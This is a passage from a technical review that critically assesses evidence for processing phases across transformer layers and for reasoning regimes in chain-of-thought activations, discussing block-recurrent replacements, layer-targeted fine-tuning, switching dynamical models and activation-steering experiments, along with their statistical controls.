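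Busigin and Pinter measured redundancy within detokenization. In longer words, the middle tokens relay information from the first token to the last. Corrupting all the middle tokens of a five-token word together reduced success by up to 21%, which was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting each token alone. In four-token words, the ratio was 1.4. The combined drop was larger because, when only one middle token was corrupted, the others still relayed some of the same information.

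The same comparison can test a boundary. Let $E(i)$ be the effect of deleting layer $i$, and $E(i,j)$ the effect of deleting layers $i$ and $j$ together. The excess is

$$I(i,j) = E(i,j) - E(i) - E(j).$$

If layers in one stage can stand in for each other and layers in different stages cannot, $I$ should be larger for pairs within a stage than for pairs that straddle a boundary. The comparison should use pairs that are equally far apart, because neighbouring layers tend to do similar work anyway. A positive $I$ does not by itself show redundancy, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. Deleting two layers that push the output equally in the same direction therefore has about four times the effect of deleting one, even with no redundancy. Replacing an entire stage at once avoids testing every pair but gives less information about where the stage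 ends.

Redundancy complicates the sentiment experiment as well. An early patch may fail to carry over the sentiment labels even if the patched vector contained them, because later layers may read the MMLU prompt again and overwrite them. To test this, the analyst could apply the early patch and then block attention to the MMLU question and its examples in all later layers. If the model then answers "positive" or "negative", it had collected the options before the supposed boundary. If it gives neither a letter nor a sentiment label, that would support the original account, provided that the unpatched model can still answer with a letter when the same attention is blocked after the boundary.

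## Replacing a whole phase with one reused block

If all the layers in a phase do the same job, one layer used several times should be able to replace them. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested this idea on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Their Block-Recurrent Hypothesis is that a few blocks can reproduce all $L$ layers of a trained network, where a block is one transformer layer that runs several times with the same weights. If $f_\ell(x)$ is the network's activation after layer $\ell$ for image $x$, and block $B_j$ runs $n_j$ times, the hypothesis requires

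$$\mathbb{E}_x \left\lVert f_\ell(x) - \left(B_k^{(n_k)} \circ \dots \circ B_1^{(n_1)}\right)(x) \right\rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

at every layer, with $k$ much smaller than $L$. Any network satisfies this if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so the evidence has to come from how well an actual replacement works, and from whether other replacements work equally well.

### Finding the phases

To decide which layers should share a block, Jacobs and colleagues use the block-finding algorithm introduced earlier. They first compute the cosine similarity $S_{pq}$ between each token's vectors at layers $p$ and $q$, averaged over 10,000 images. A phase that runs from layer $i$ to layer $j$ and has $n$ layers scores

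$$g(i,j) = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{p=i}^{j} \sum_{q=i}^{j} S_{pq}.$$

For a chosen number of phases, they find the division with the highest total score. They call this a max-cut search because grouping similar layers together puts the cuts between dissimilar ones. Each phase's average counts equally, whatever the phase's length. The average includes each layer's similarity to itself, which is 1, so a phase of one layer would get a perfect score. The method therefore needs a minimum phase length.

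The search divided the 12-layer version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, into two phases by cutting after layer 7. For three phases it cut after layers 7 and 10, and for four, after layers 4, 7 and 10. The search starts afresh for each number of phases, so a cut is free to move. If the activations turned by the same small angle at every layer, adding a third phase would move the cut, as it did in the steady drift. The cut after layer 7 stayed in place, which is some evidence against a steady turn. It is not conclusive, because the score can also keep a cut in place on a smooth path. For example, if similarity falls linearly with the distance between layers, the best division is one long phase and several of the minimum length.

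### Training the replacement

The replacement network, called Raptor, has one block for each phase, and each block has the same design as a DINOv2 layer. The blocks first learn separately. In teacher forcing, a block receives the original network's activation at one layer and has to produce the activation at the next. This is easy to learn, but in use the block receives its own output, so small errors build up. Autoregressive training prepares it for this by feeding it its own predictions. The loss combines the two,

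$$\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{TF}} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}},$$

and $\lambda$ falls from 0.5 to 0 over the first five of 20 passes through the training images. The blocks then train together for another 20 passes, using only their own predictions.

Jacobs and colleagues trained a linear probe on each network's final activations to classify ImageNet photographs. The original network reached 84.5% accuracy. Raptor reached 81.2% with two blocks (96% of the original's accuracy), 83.0% with three (98%), and 83.2% with four. It did less well on ADE20k, where a model has to label every pixel. Raptor scored 39.6 with two blocks and 43.0 with three, below both the original (47.5) and the small version of DINOv2 (44.6).

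Raptor's blocks behave differently at each layer because each includes a small network that turns the layer number into scaling factors for the attention update, the feed-forward update and the output. Adding this network modestly raised the accuracy of an early three-block version, from 72.7% to 75.2%. The headline results therefore come from blocks that are rescaled at each layer, not from pure repetition.

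### Moving the boundaries

High accuracy does not show that the phases are in the right places. The most important comparison is with the same replacement using different boundaries. Jacobs and colleagues made this comparison on a smaller problem. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to classify CIFAR-100 images, then trained Raptor models with max-cut boundaries and with 10 random sets of boundaries. The max-cut models often scored more than one standard deviation above the random models' average. If the random results follow a normal distribution, about one random division in six would also exceed the average by that much.

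Ten random divisions are also too few for a firm result. Even if max-cut beat all ten, the p-value would be $1/11$, or 0.09. With two phases, a 12-layer network has only 11 possible cuts, so the analyst could try them all. Most of these cuts are lopsided, and an equal division would be a stronger baseline. In DINOv2, the max-cut boundary for two phases is one layer from the middle. Jacobs and colleagues don't report results for an equal division, and their ImageNet results include no comparison with other boundaries.

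In a test of the DINOv2 phases, replacing individual layers with copies of others from the same phase preserved accuracy, whereas copies from another phase made it collapse. But layers in the same phase are also closer together, which might explain the result. With a cut after layer 7, two layers in the same phase are 2.5 layers apart on average, and two layers in different phases are 6 apart. An arbitrary cut near the middle would give a similar imbalance, so a fair test would compare copies from equally distant layers, such as replacing layer 7 with layer 6 or layer 8.

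Raptor also reproduced the activations of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones, so good reconstruction is not by itself evidence of learned phases. Untrained residual networks are probably easier to reproduce because each layer changes the activations only slightly, as in the random networks that Pandey and colleagues analysed, and a block that does almost nothing is already a good replacement. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the phases come partly from the residual design and partly from training. In their small networks, skipping random layers during training made the layers more similar and the network easier for Raptor to reproduce.

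### Redundancy without repetition

In *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) accept that the layers in a phase are redundant but dispute that they repeat one computation. In a residual network, independent layers that each make a small change will produce the same block of high similarity as one layer applied repeatedly. Successfully replacing a phase with a repeated block therefore shows only that the phase has a simpler substitute.

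Suppose, for example, that three layers turn a vector by 10, 20 and 30 degrees. One block that turns it by 20 degrees and runs three times produces the same final vector. After the first and second runs, the vector is 10 degrees away from the original network's vector at that point, a cosine similarity of 0.98. A single turn of 60 degrees would also produce the same final vector, but the original network neither repeats a turn nor makes one of 60 degrees.

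Tomar and colleagues built the single-step version, called Transformer-Within-Transformer (TWT). They set a limit on how far the activations may move within a phase and find the fewest phases that stay within it. They replace each phase with one new layer that runs once. They initialize this layer with either one of the phase's original layers or the average of those layers, whichever best maps the phase's input to its output. They then train the whole network to match the original's activations at the end of each phase.

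The next table gives ImageNet accuracy when each method keeps six layers from each of three 12-layer models. Raptor still runs 12 steps, so it needs about twice as much computation as TWT. WDPruning, an older method, keeps the first six layers regardless of the phases.

| Model | Original | Raptor | TWT | WDPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 83.1 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| DINOv2 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
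| DINOv3 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.1 |

TWT and Raptor score within 0.2 points of each other, so classification does not seem to need the repeated steps. The test is fairly mild, because each new layer replaces only two old ones on average. With five layers, TWT scored one point below Raptor on DINOv2. It also scored lower on ADE20k with six layers, by 1.3 points on DINOv2 and 1.7 on DINOv3, so the intermediate steps may matter more for labelling pixels.

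The pruning results raise doubts about the phases themselves. With five layers, WDPruning, which does not use the phases, was within 0.1 points of TWT on all three models. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the boundaries. Tomar and colleagues do not report results for TWT with its boundaries moved.

TWT does not prove that the original layers are independent either, since three equal turns of 20 degrees could also be replaced by a single turn. The account based on small changes also has an exception in the last layers of DINOv2 and DINOv3, where Tomar and colleagues found that each update is larger than the activation it is added to. A more direct test would give the same activation to every layer in a phase and compare the updates, which should match if the layers repeat one computation and differ if they are independent.

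All of these results come from image models, including two that Tomar and colleagues tested on tissue samples. Researchers have built language models that reuse layers, but to study a different question. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) turns the middle 12 layers of a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model into a loop. Looping these 12 different layers in their original order adds computation but doesn't test whether one layer can replace many. *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* (2026) divides its reused layers into groups of equal size, and the designer chooses the number of groups.

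### One block for the whole network

If one block can replace a phase, it might also replace the whole network. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, tried this with reViT, a vision transformer that runs a single block 12 or 24 times. The attention weights are the same at every step. The feed-forward weights are a mixture of $E$ stored sets, called experts:

$$\theta_t = \sum_{e=1}^{E} g_{t,e}\,\theta_e.$$

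The proportions $g_{t,e}$ depend only on how far through the network step $t$ is, so every image gets the same mixture at a given step.

Bulat and colleagues trained reViT from scratch on ImageNet in three sizes. With four experts, the medium model reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for a standard 12-layer transformer that stores almost four times as many parameters. The large model reached 83.8%, just below the 84.1% of a standard 24-layer model, but the small model fell short by 1.7 points. Without the experts, the medium model's accuracy dropped to 76.4%, so the result depends mostly on letting the block change with depth.

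They also trained reViT to reproduce the final activations of DINOv2, which allows a rough comparison with Raptor:

| Replacement for DINOv2 | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k score |
|---|---|---|
| One block, no experts | 79.4 | 39.7 |
| Two blocks (Raptor) | 81.2 | 39.6 |
| One block, two experts | 82.2 | 43.0 |
| Three blocks (Raptor) | 83.0 | 43.0 |
| One block, three experts | 83.1 | 43.6 |
| Four blocks (Raptor) | 83.2 | 43.6 |
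| One block, four experts | 83.5 | 44.6 |
| Original network | 84.5 | 47.5 |

The first row provides a baseline that was missing from Raptor's results. A single block with no experts and no information about depth recovers 94% of DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy, so the 96% that two blocks recover is weak evidence for two phases. The comparison is not exact, since reViT trained for longer and only had to match the final activations, whereas Raptor had to match every layer.

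The table also shows why counting blocks is a poor way to count phases. A block with four experts stores as many sets of feed-forward weights as four Raptor blocks, so the same network could have one phase or four, depending on whether we count blocks or sets of weights. It could also have none, because the mixture of experts changes continuously with depth. When Bulat and colleagues trained a version to run at different depths, the same weights worked with 8 to 24 steps, and ADE20k performance was best at 16.

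Diminishing returns do not show how many phases a network has either, because any network will have them once extra capacity stops helping much. Raptor gained 1.8 points from a third block but only 0.2 from a fourth, which might suggest three phases. The gains from extra experts in reViT also shrink, from 2.8 points to 0.9 and then 0.4.

Bulat and colleagues found something that looks like phases inside reViT. At most depths one expert has the largest share of the mixture, and each expert leads over one unbroken stretch of steps, although no term in the training objective encourages this. But the design makes such stretches likely. If each expert's score changed linearly with depth, no expert could lead in two separate stretches. The actual scores come from a small network with 16 hidden units, so they can curve, but they will usually do so smoothly.

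The version without experts applies identical weights at every step, yet its CKA heatmap has the same broad band of similar neighbouring layers as DINOv2's. A heatmap like this therefore cannot show how many different computations a network contains.

### When a segmentation improves fine-tuning

Usefulness might also be evidence for a segmentation. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, divide the layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B into those that turn text into concepts, those that reason, and those that turn the result back into text. They split the reasoning layers into active and idle ones, find the segment that matters most for a task, and fine-tune only that segment.

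The first boundary is placed by comparing the activations for the same question in two languages. If $g_k$ is the similarity at layer $k$, the boundary is where $g_{k+1} - 2g_k + g_{k-1}$ first changes sign. The earliest layer this rule can return is layer 2 (counting from zero), and it returned layer 2 for nearly every task in Llama. If the similarity followed a straight line with independent noise, the rule would still return layer 2 about 73% of the time. The similarity does rise steeply in the first few layers, from 0.58 to 0.77 on one task, but the rule's result is poor evidence that a stage ends there.

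Shao and colleagues measure each segment's importance by storing its weights at low precision and seeing how much accuracy falls. They also do the reverse, keeping only that segment at full precision. The active reasoning segment ranked as most important in seven of eight combinations of model and task. It is also by far the longest, with at least 18 of Llama's 32 layers, compared with two each for the first and last segments. Damaging 18 layers will usually do more harm than damaging two, wherever they are in the model.

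Fine-tuning the chosen segment gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning every layer in seven of the eight combinations, and took 11% less time on average. Some of the gains were small, such as 53.6% against 53.3% on a logical deduction task. In Qwen, the chosen segment covers 21 to 23 of the 28 layers, so training it is almost the same as training them all.

The most informative case is Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the method chose only the first two layers. Training only those two layers gave 74.0% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for training every layer. AdaLoRA, which spread the same number of trainable parameters over the whole network, reached 72.4%. Most of the improvement may therefore come from training fewer parameters, and a smaller part from the choice of layers.

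Choosing the right layers could bring a clear benefit even if the model had no stages. If the value of training a layer rose and fell gradually with depth, training a segment near the peak would beat training the whole network. Shao and colleagues also fine-tune the other segments and report that the chosen one does better in most cases, but those segments differ in length.

A better control would be to fine-tune a segment of the same length at every possible position. A two-layer segment has 31 possible positions in Llama, so if the chosen segment performed best, the p-value would be $1/31$, or about 0.03. With four seeds for each position, this would take about four days on a single graphics card at the speed Shao and colleagues report. The test would be almost useless for a 23-layer segment in Qwen, because the segment has only six possible positions and any two of them share at least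 18 layers.

Winning this comparison would show that the method finds good layers to train. To support a stage boundary, accuracy would also have to stay roughly level as a two-layer segment moves within a stage, then change abruptly when the segment crosses the predicted boundary. If accuracy changes gradually from position to position, the segmentation may still be a good guide to fine-tuning, but it has not located a boundary.

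## Reasoning regimes inferred from chain-of-thought activations

The regimes that researchers look for in a chain of thought can recur, unlike stages through depth. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) applied all four tests to such regimes. They chose the number of regimes by BIC, shuffled the sentences as a null, repeated the analysis across models, and intervened on the activations.

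### One rule of motion for each regime

An HMM usually gives each state a typical position. A switching dynamical system gives each regime a rule of motion, so the same position can lead to different places under different regimes. Let $z_t$ be the vector for sentence $t$ and $s_t$ its regime, one of $K$. Then

$$z_{t+1} = b_k + A_k z_t + \varepsilon \quad \text{if } s_t = k, \qquad T_{ij} = P(s_{t+1} = j \mid s_t = i).$$

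The matrix $A_k$ and vector $b_k$ define the rule for regime $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise whose size can also differ between regimes. The matrix $T$ gives the probabilities of moving between regimes. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) describes the general form, which treats $z$ itself as hidden and adds an equation for noisy measurements of it. The studies of reasoning below use versions in which the analyst observes $z$ directly.

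This model represents steady drift better than an HMM does. A single regime with $A = I$ and $b = d$ describes a path that moves by $d$ at every sentence, so the model needs only one regime ($K = 1$) to fit the drift that produced false stages earlier.

A single smooth but curved rule of motion can still look like two regimes. Suppose the current values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the next value is always the square of the current one. One straight line explains 93.8% of the variance in the next value, two lines that each cover half the range explain 99.6%, and three explain 99.9%. The fit improves clearly with the second line but barely with the third, so an analyst could easily report two regimes.

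Linderman and colleagues' switching model closely approximated even the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system that follows smooth equations. They used a "recurrent" version, in which the probability of switching depends on the position $z$ as well as the current regime. In the standard version above, that probability depends only on the current regime, so the model cannot learn that a switch happens whenever the path enters a certain region.

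In the simplest recurrent version, position alone determines the probability of each next regime. If this version predicts held-out traces as well as one that also uses the previous regime, the regimes may be only labels for different regions of a smooth landscape. Neither of the studies below reports this comparison.

### Four regimes from eight models

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer residual stream at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 chains of thought from eight models. The chains contained about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions, or only about four per chain, so a chain had little time to settle into a regime, leave it and return.

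Carson and Reisizadeh reduced the vectors to 40 principal components, which kept about half the variance. A single linear rule for all sentences predicted the next vector with an $R^2$ of 0.51. The distribution of its error sizes had several peaks, which they compared to a particle that settles in one of several wells and occasionally jumps to another. To count the regimes, they fitted mixtures of Gaussians to the errors, and BIC and AIC supported four. They say the true structure is more complex and justify using four partly because it keeps the model manageable.

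Several peaks can appear without several regimes. The mixture ignores sentence order, so it cannot distinguish a lasting regime from an isolated large error. A curved rule also leaves errors that differ between regions. The corpus combines models and question sets, each of which may have its own typical error size. Showing the peaks separately for each model would rule out that last explanation.

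The four-regime model reached an $R^2$ of 0.68 on held-out chains. In a separate comparison, it reached 0.74, against 0.58 for a one-regime model with the same 40 components. This gain is sizeable, but its meaning depends on which sentences the analyst uses to infer the regime. The prediction formula uses only sentences up to the current one, whereas the forward–backward algorithm that Carson and Reisizadeh name for inferring regimes also uses later sentences.

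If every step landed one unit above or below the linear prediction at random, two regimes, one for each direction, would fit the data perfectly as long as the analyst inferred the regime after seeing the step. They would not help predict the step beforehand. A forward-only calculation, which infers the regime only from earlier steps, would show whether the 0.74 reflects prediction or only a fit made after the fact.

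In a separate experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into the prompts and compared their switching model with a smooth nonlinear one, a small recurrent neural network. The switching model, with three regimes, scored 0.72 on Llama-2-70B. The recurrent network scored lower, at 0.48 according to their table and about 0.57 according to their text. But the inserted misinformation was itself a sudden change, and the same doubt about timing applies.

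The fitted rules also depended heavily on the model. Rules learned from Llama-2-70B on school mathematics scored 0.73 on the same model and task, 0.65 on the same model with a different question set, and 0.48 on Mistral-7B with the original task.

### Base and reasoning models compared

Harrasse and colleagues asked whether training a model to reason changes its regimes. They compared four base models with versions trained to reason. Three of these versions were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The fourth was QwQ-32B, which they compared with Qwen2.5-32B. The prompts came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics), SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

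They took the residual stream at the last token of each sentence and reduced it with a contrastive encoder in the style of CEBRA, a method from neuroscience. The encoder is a network that learns to place neighbouring sentences close together and other sentences far apart. For a sentence $t$, its neighbour $t^+$ and a set of unrelated sentences $t^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_t \cdot z_{t^+}/\tau)}{\exp(z_t \cdot z_{t^+}/\tau) + \sum_{t^-} \exp(z_t \cdot z_{t^-}/\tau)},$$

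where every $z$ has length 1 and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The unrelated sentences come from distant parts of the same trace or from other problems.

They fitted the switching model with 50 rounds of expectation-maximisation, the general form of the Baum–Welch algorithm, using weighted regression to refit each regime's rule. They then used BIC to choose $K$. In $d$ dimensions, each regime has $d^2 + d$ parameters for its rule and $d(d+1)/2$ for its noise, besides the transition probabilities.

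Harrasse and colleagues argue that reasoning training reorganises a model's internal dynamics so that it can stay in one mode of work for several sentences before changing to another. They do not claim that a switching system literally generates the activations. Their argument relies on the agreement of many results, including differences between the paired models, controls for several biases, a match between regimes and sentence content, and interventions.

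The next table gives their main measurements, with standard deviations across benchmarks and seeds. The effective number of regimes is $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of sentences in regime $k$, so rarely used regimes add little to it. Persistence is the share of sentences that stay in the previous sentence's regime.

| Model | Version | Effective regimes | Persistence | Distance from uniform | Spectral gap |
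|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Base | 4.60 ± 1.32 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.20 ± 0.09 |
| | Reasoning | 4.65 ± 0.73 | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Base | 2.60 ± 0.66 | 0.78 ± 0.12 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.10 |
| | Reasoning | 5.30 ± 1.27 | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
| Qwen-14B | Base | 3.00 ± 0.71 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.17 ± 0.13 |
| | Reasoning | 5.80 ± 1.86 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
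| Qwen2.5/QwQ-32B | Base | 5.25 ± 1.25 | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.55 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.06 |
| | Reasoning | 5.59 ± 1.11 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |

The number of regimes roughly doubled between the base and reasoning versions in two of the Qwen pairs and barely changed in the other two pairs. In Llama, the base version used more regimes on three of the four benchmarks. The figures for the three smaller pairs come from the last layer, although Harrasse and colleagues recommend middle layers because the last layer mostly reflects the next token. In a middle layer, the Llama comparison of averages reverses, with 4.80 regimes for the base version and 4.55 for the reasoning version, but the large difference in Qwen-1.5B remains.

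### A measure that repeats the others

The distance from uniform rose in all four pairs, and Harrasse and colleagues treat it as their most consistent evidence that reasoning training makes transitions more structured. It is the average total variation distance between each row of $T$ and a row that gives every regime the same probability. If staying put is the only move with a probability above $1/K$, a row with staying probability $p$ has a distance of exactly

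$$p - \frac{1}{K},$$

however the remaining probability is divided among the other regimes. If we use the persistence and effective number of regimes in the table for $p$ and $K$, the formula reproduces all eight distances to within 0.02. For Qwen-1.5B it gives 0.40 and 0.60, compared with the reported 0.39 and 0.61. The distance therefore adds almost nothing to those two columns. In Qwen-1.5B, it rose because BIC chose more regimes.

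In the runs where Harrasse and colleagues fixed the number of regimes at five, subtracting $p - 0.2$ from the reported distance leaves an average of 0.05 in the base models and less than 0.01 in the reasoning models. By this measure, the reasoning models' transitions have almost no structure apart from a tendency to stay in the same regime.

The spectral gap, $1 - |\lambda_2|$, gives some extra information. Here $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of $T$ in absolute value, and a small gap means that the starting regime affects the chain's later states for a long time. For five regimes with an average leaving probability of 0.21, the gap would be 0.26 if every switch went to a random other regime, and 0.05 if the regimes lay in a row and switches went only to neighbours. The Qwen-1.5B reasoning model's gap of 0.07 is closer to the value for a row, although one very persistent regime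 could also lower the gap. A smooth path that wanders back and forth would produce such a row when cut into five pieces.

The similarity scores also overstate how closely the regimes recur across benchmarks. Harrasse and colleagues trained one encoder on GSM8K, used it unchanged on the other benchmarks, and fitted four regimes to each benchmark. The similarity of the transition matrices was at least 0.85 among GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro, and lower for MATH-500. But their formula gives at least 0.80 to any two four-regime matrices with a 0.8 probability of staying in each regime, even if the matrices have no switches between regimes in common. Repeating the analysis with different seeds doesn't replace testing more networks, because every repeat uses the same pair of trained models.

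Harrasse and colleagues also fine-tuned a model themselves, which removes some of the uncertainty about how the paired models differ. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. In the first quarter of training, the effective number of regimes rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500, but persistence fell over the run. They suggest that persistence may need longer training or training that updates all the weights.

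The paper's proposed explanation for persistence is that reinforcement learning rewards the whole trace, which favours continuing with a coherent strategy. This does not directly explain results from models trained to imitate written traces, including this one.

### What the controls exclude

Reasoning models solve more problems than base models, so their regimes might only reflect the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Harrasse and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with five regimes on problems that both the base and reasoning models had solved. In Qwen-14B, an unbroken stay in a regime lasted 2.86 sentences on average in the base model and 8.65 in the reasoning model. In Qwen-1.5B, the averages were 2.18 and 4.73. With more than 1,000 problems for each pair, this is good evidence that correctness alone doesn't explain the difference in these two pairs. The comparison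 doesn't test for drift, since a correct trace can drift as smoothly as an incorrect one.

The encoder might also create persistence by pulling neighbouring sentences together. To test this, they retrained it on pairs of non-adjacent sentences drawn at random from the same trace. The reasoning version still had higher persistence in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so the original pairing cannot be the whole explanation. But the new pairing pulls every sentence of a trace towards the others, which could keep a whole trace in one regime. This control also doesn't rule out smooth drift, because the switching model still received the sentences in their true order.

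They also varied the strength of what they call a persistence prior from 0, which removes it, to 5. This changed the effective number of regimes by at most 0.10 and the distance from uniform by less than 0.01. As written in their equations, however, the prior adds the same amount to every transition, including transitions out of a regime. It therefore never favoured staying in a regime, so removing it is a weak test that a drifting path would easily pass.

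Shuffling the sentences was the most severe control. In the original order, switching improved the $R^2$ over a single linear rule by between 0.035 and 0.116 on GSM8K and MATH-500. After shuffling, switching lowered the $R^2$ in every case, by between 0.047 and 0.437. The regimes therefore depend on the order of the sentences and not just on which activations a trace contains.

Two details complicate this result. A switching model whose regimes all share one rule is identical to the single linear model, so it should score close to zero on shuffled data if the fitting and scoring work well. Losses as large as 0.4 suggest overfitting or a penalty for guessing the wrong regime. Also, on the real order, adding regimes improved prediction more for the base version than for the reasoning version in all six comparisons. This fits poorly with the idea that reasoning training brings out the regimes.

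A switching model's gain on smooth motion would also disappear after shuffling. In the squaring example, two lines improve the $R^2$ by 0.059, which is within the range of the real gains, and this improvement depends just as much on each value being followed by its true successor. Shuffling sentences therefore has the same weakness as shuffling layers. A better null would be to simulate traces from a smooth nonlinear rule fitted to the real ones, then run them through the encoder, the switching model and the choice of $K$.

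### Longer traces, longer stays

Harrasse and colleagues do not report the lengths of the traces, and none of the controls matched them for length. Reasoning models tend to write far more. Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) counted an average of 150 steps per answer in *PRISM* when a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered science questions.

Longer traces can have higher persistence simply because they are longer. Suppose a trace moves gradually from the problem to the answer, and the analyst's five regimes divide it into equal parts. With 14 sentences, each stay lasts 2.8 sentences and persistence is 0.69, while with 43 sentences, each stay lasts 8.6 sentences and persistence is 0.90. These figures are close to those for Qwen-14B on problems that both versions solved, where stays averaged 2.86 sentences and persistence was 0.71 for the base model, compared with 8.65 sentences and 0.90 for the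 reasoning model. The example does not prove that length caused the reported difference, but it shows that the difference could arise without any change in how the model moves from start to finish.

Longer traces can also raise the number of regimes because they supply more sentences, and with more data, selecting the model using BIC can add regimes that correct smaller misfits. To remove both effects, an analyst could fit equal numbers of sentences from each version and compare the versions on problems where their traces are about equally long.

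The evidence so far supports the view that activations change differently from sentence to sentence in base and reasoning models. In two models, answer correctness does not fully explain this difference. It is still unclear whether the activations jump between distinct regimes or follow a smooth curved path, and what role trace length plays.

### Comparing regimes with labelled sentences

If regimes correspond to kinds of work, they should match each sentence's role in the reasoning. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence, for example as planning, calculating or checking. In the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. The switching model was fitted without these labels, so the match is independent evidence that the regimes are meaningful. The strength of this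 evidence depends on the regime's share of all sentences, since 68% would be unremarkable if the regime contained 60% of them. The match also provides little evidence about dynamics, because a clustering method that ignored order might group sentences beginning with "Wait" equally well.

Chang and colleagues start with the labels instead of using them as a check. A language model sorts each step of a trace into one of four categories, such as computation or verification. Within each category, a Gaussian mixture then assigns each step's layers to regimes. A "bridge matrix" gives the probability of the next step's category and first-layer regime, given the current step's category and last-layer regime.

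This method does not need to discover the kinds of work from activations, but any mistakes in the labels carry over to its results. After the first layer, the statistical model treats each layer as an independent draw from the same mixture, so reordering the later layers would not change the fit. The regimes are therefore not strictly stages through depth.

The labels also help check the assumption that the next regime depends only on the current one. Harrasse and colleagues found that, for most of the reasoning models' regime sequences, this assumption gave a lower BIC than a two-step memory. But they had inferred those sequences with a model that already made the assumption. Chang and colleagues analysed the labelled categories, which no such model had smoothed, and found that a two-step memory gave the lowest BIC.

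### Swapping labels inside the fitted model

Harrasse and colleagues describe two experiments as causal. In one, the state-swap test, they kept the fitted rules but permuted the regime labels, so that sentences assigned to one regime received another regime's rule. This lowered the $R^2$, averaged over 50 permutations, for every model and benchmark, with larger drops in later layers. They conclude that the regimes have different dynamics and are not interchangeable clusters.

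Swapping the fitted rules shows that they differ from one another, but it leaves the language model's activations and answers unchanged, so it cannot support a claim about what the network does. It also does not show that the data contain regimes, because data generated by a single smooth rule would pass the same test. In the squaring example, exchanging the two fitted lines reduces the $R^2$ from 0.996 to 0.06, because each line fits well only in its own half of the range.

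### Transplanting a reasoning model's dynamics

Before running the transplantation test, which changes the network's activations, Harrasse and colleagues checked how well rules fitted to one version of the model predicted the other. The base model's rules lost 25.1% of the native $R^2$ on reasoning traces, while the reasoning model's rules lost 17.4% on base traces. The researchers suggest that reasoning training refines dynamics already present in the base model. However, the native $R^2$ was higher for the base version in all six comparisons, which makes the percentage losses on base traces smaller. In absolute terms, each model's rules lost more in three of the six comparisons.

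In the main experiment, they paused the base model after every 20 tokens it wrote and assigned its current activation to the nearest regime of the reasoning model. They then picked the most probable next regime and calculated the direction in which that regime's rule would move the activation, compared with the average over all regimes. Finally, they converted this direction $u_t$ back into the residual stream and added

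$$\Delta h_t = 8\,\frac{u_t}{\lVert u_t \rVert}\,\min\left(1,\, 0.1\lVert h_t \rVert\right)$$

to the activation $h_t$. The model's weights did not change.

They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight steered attempts was correct.

| Base model | Benchmark | Problems | Solved with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
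| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 60% |
| Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 49 | 24% |
| Qwen-1.5B | SVAMP | 27 | 22% |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 30 | 46% |
| Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 50 | 33% |
| Llama-8B | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 28% |

Harrasse and colleagues list the unsteered score as zero in every row because of how they selected the problems, and they report no second set of unsteered attempts. Since the model samples its answers at random, it would probably have solved some of these problems on a second try.

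If the model solves a problem with probability $q$ on each attempt, it fails eight times in a row with probability $(1-q)^8$. At $q = 0.1$, a problem has a 43% chance of entering the test set and, once selected, a 57% chance of being solved at least once in eight new attempts. If success rates were evenly spread from 0 to 1 across all problems, the selected ones would have an average chance of 47% of being solved at least once in eight new attempts without steering. Real benchmarks include many problems that a small model almost never solves, so the true baseline may be much lower. Without measuring it, we cannot tell how much of the 22–60% came from steering.

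Steering may still have helped, but the experiment does not show that the regimes were responsible. Adding any vector could make the eight attempts more varied, which would raise the chance that one is correct. Harrasse and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, or with a generic direction such as the average difference between the reasoning and base models' activations. Matching the length would be easy, because the formula always adds a vector of length 8 once an activation has a length of at least 10, regardless of the size of the change the switching model predicted.

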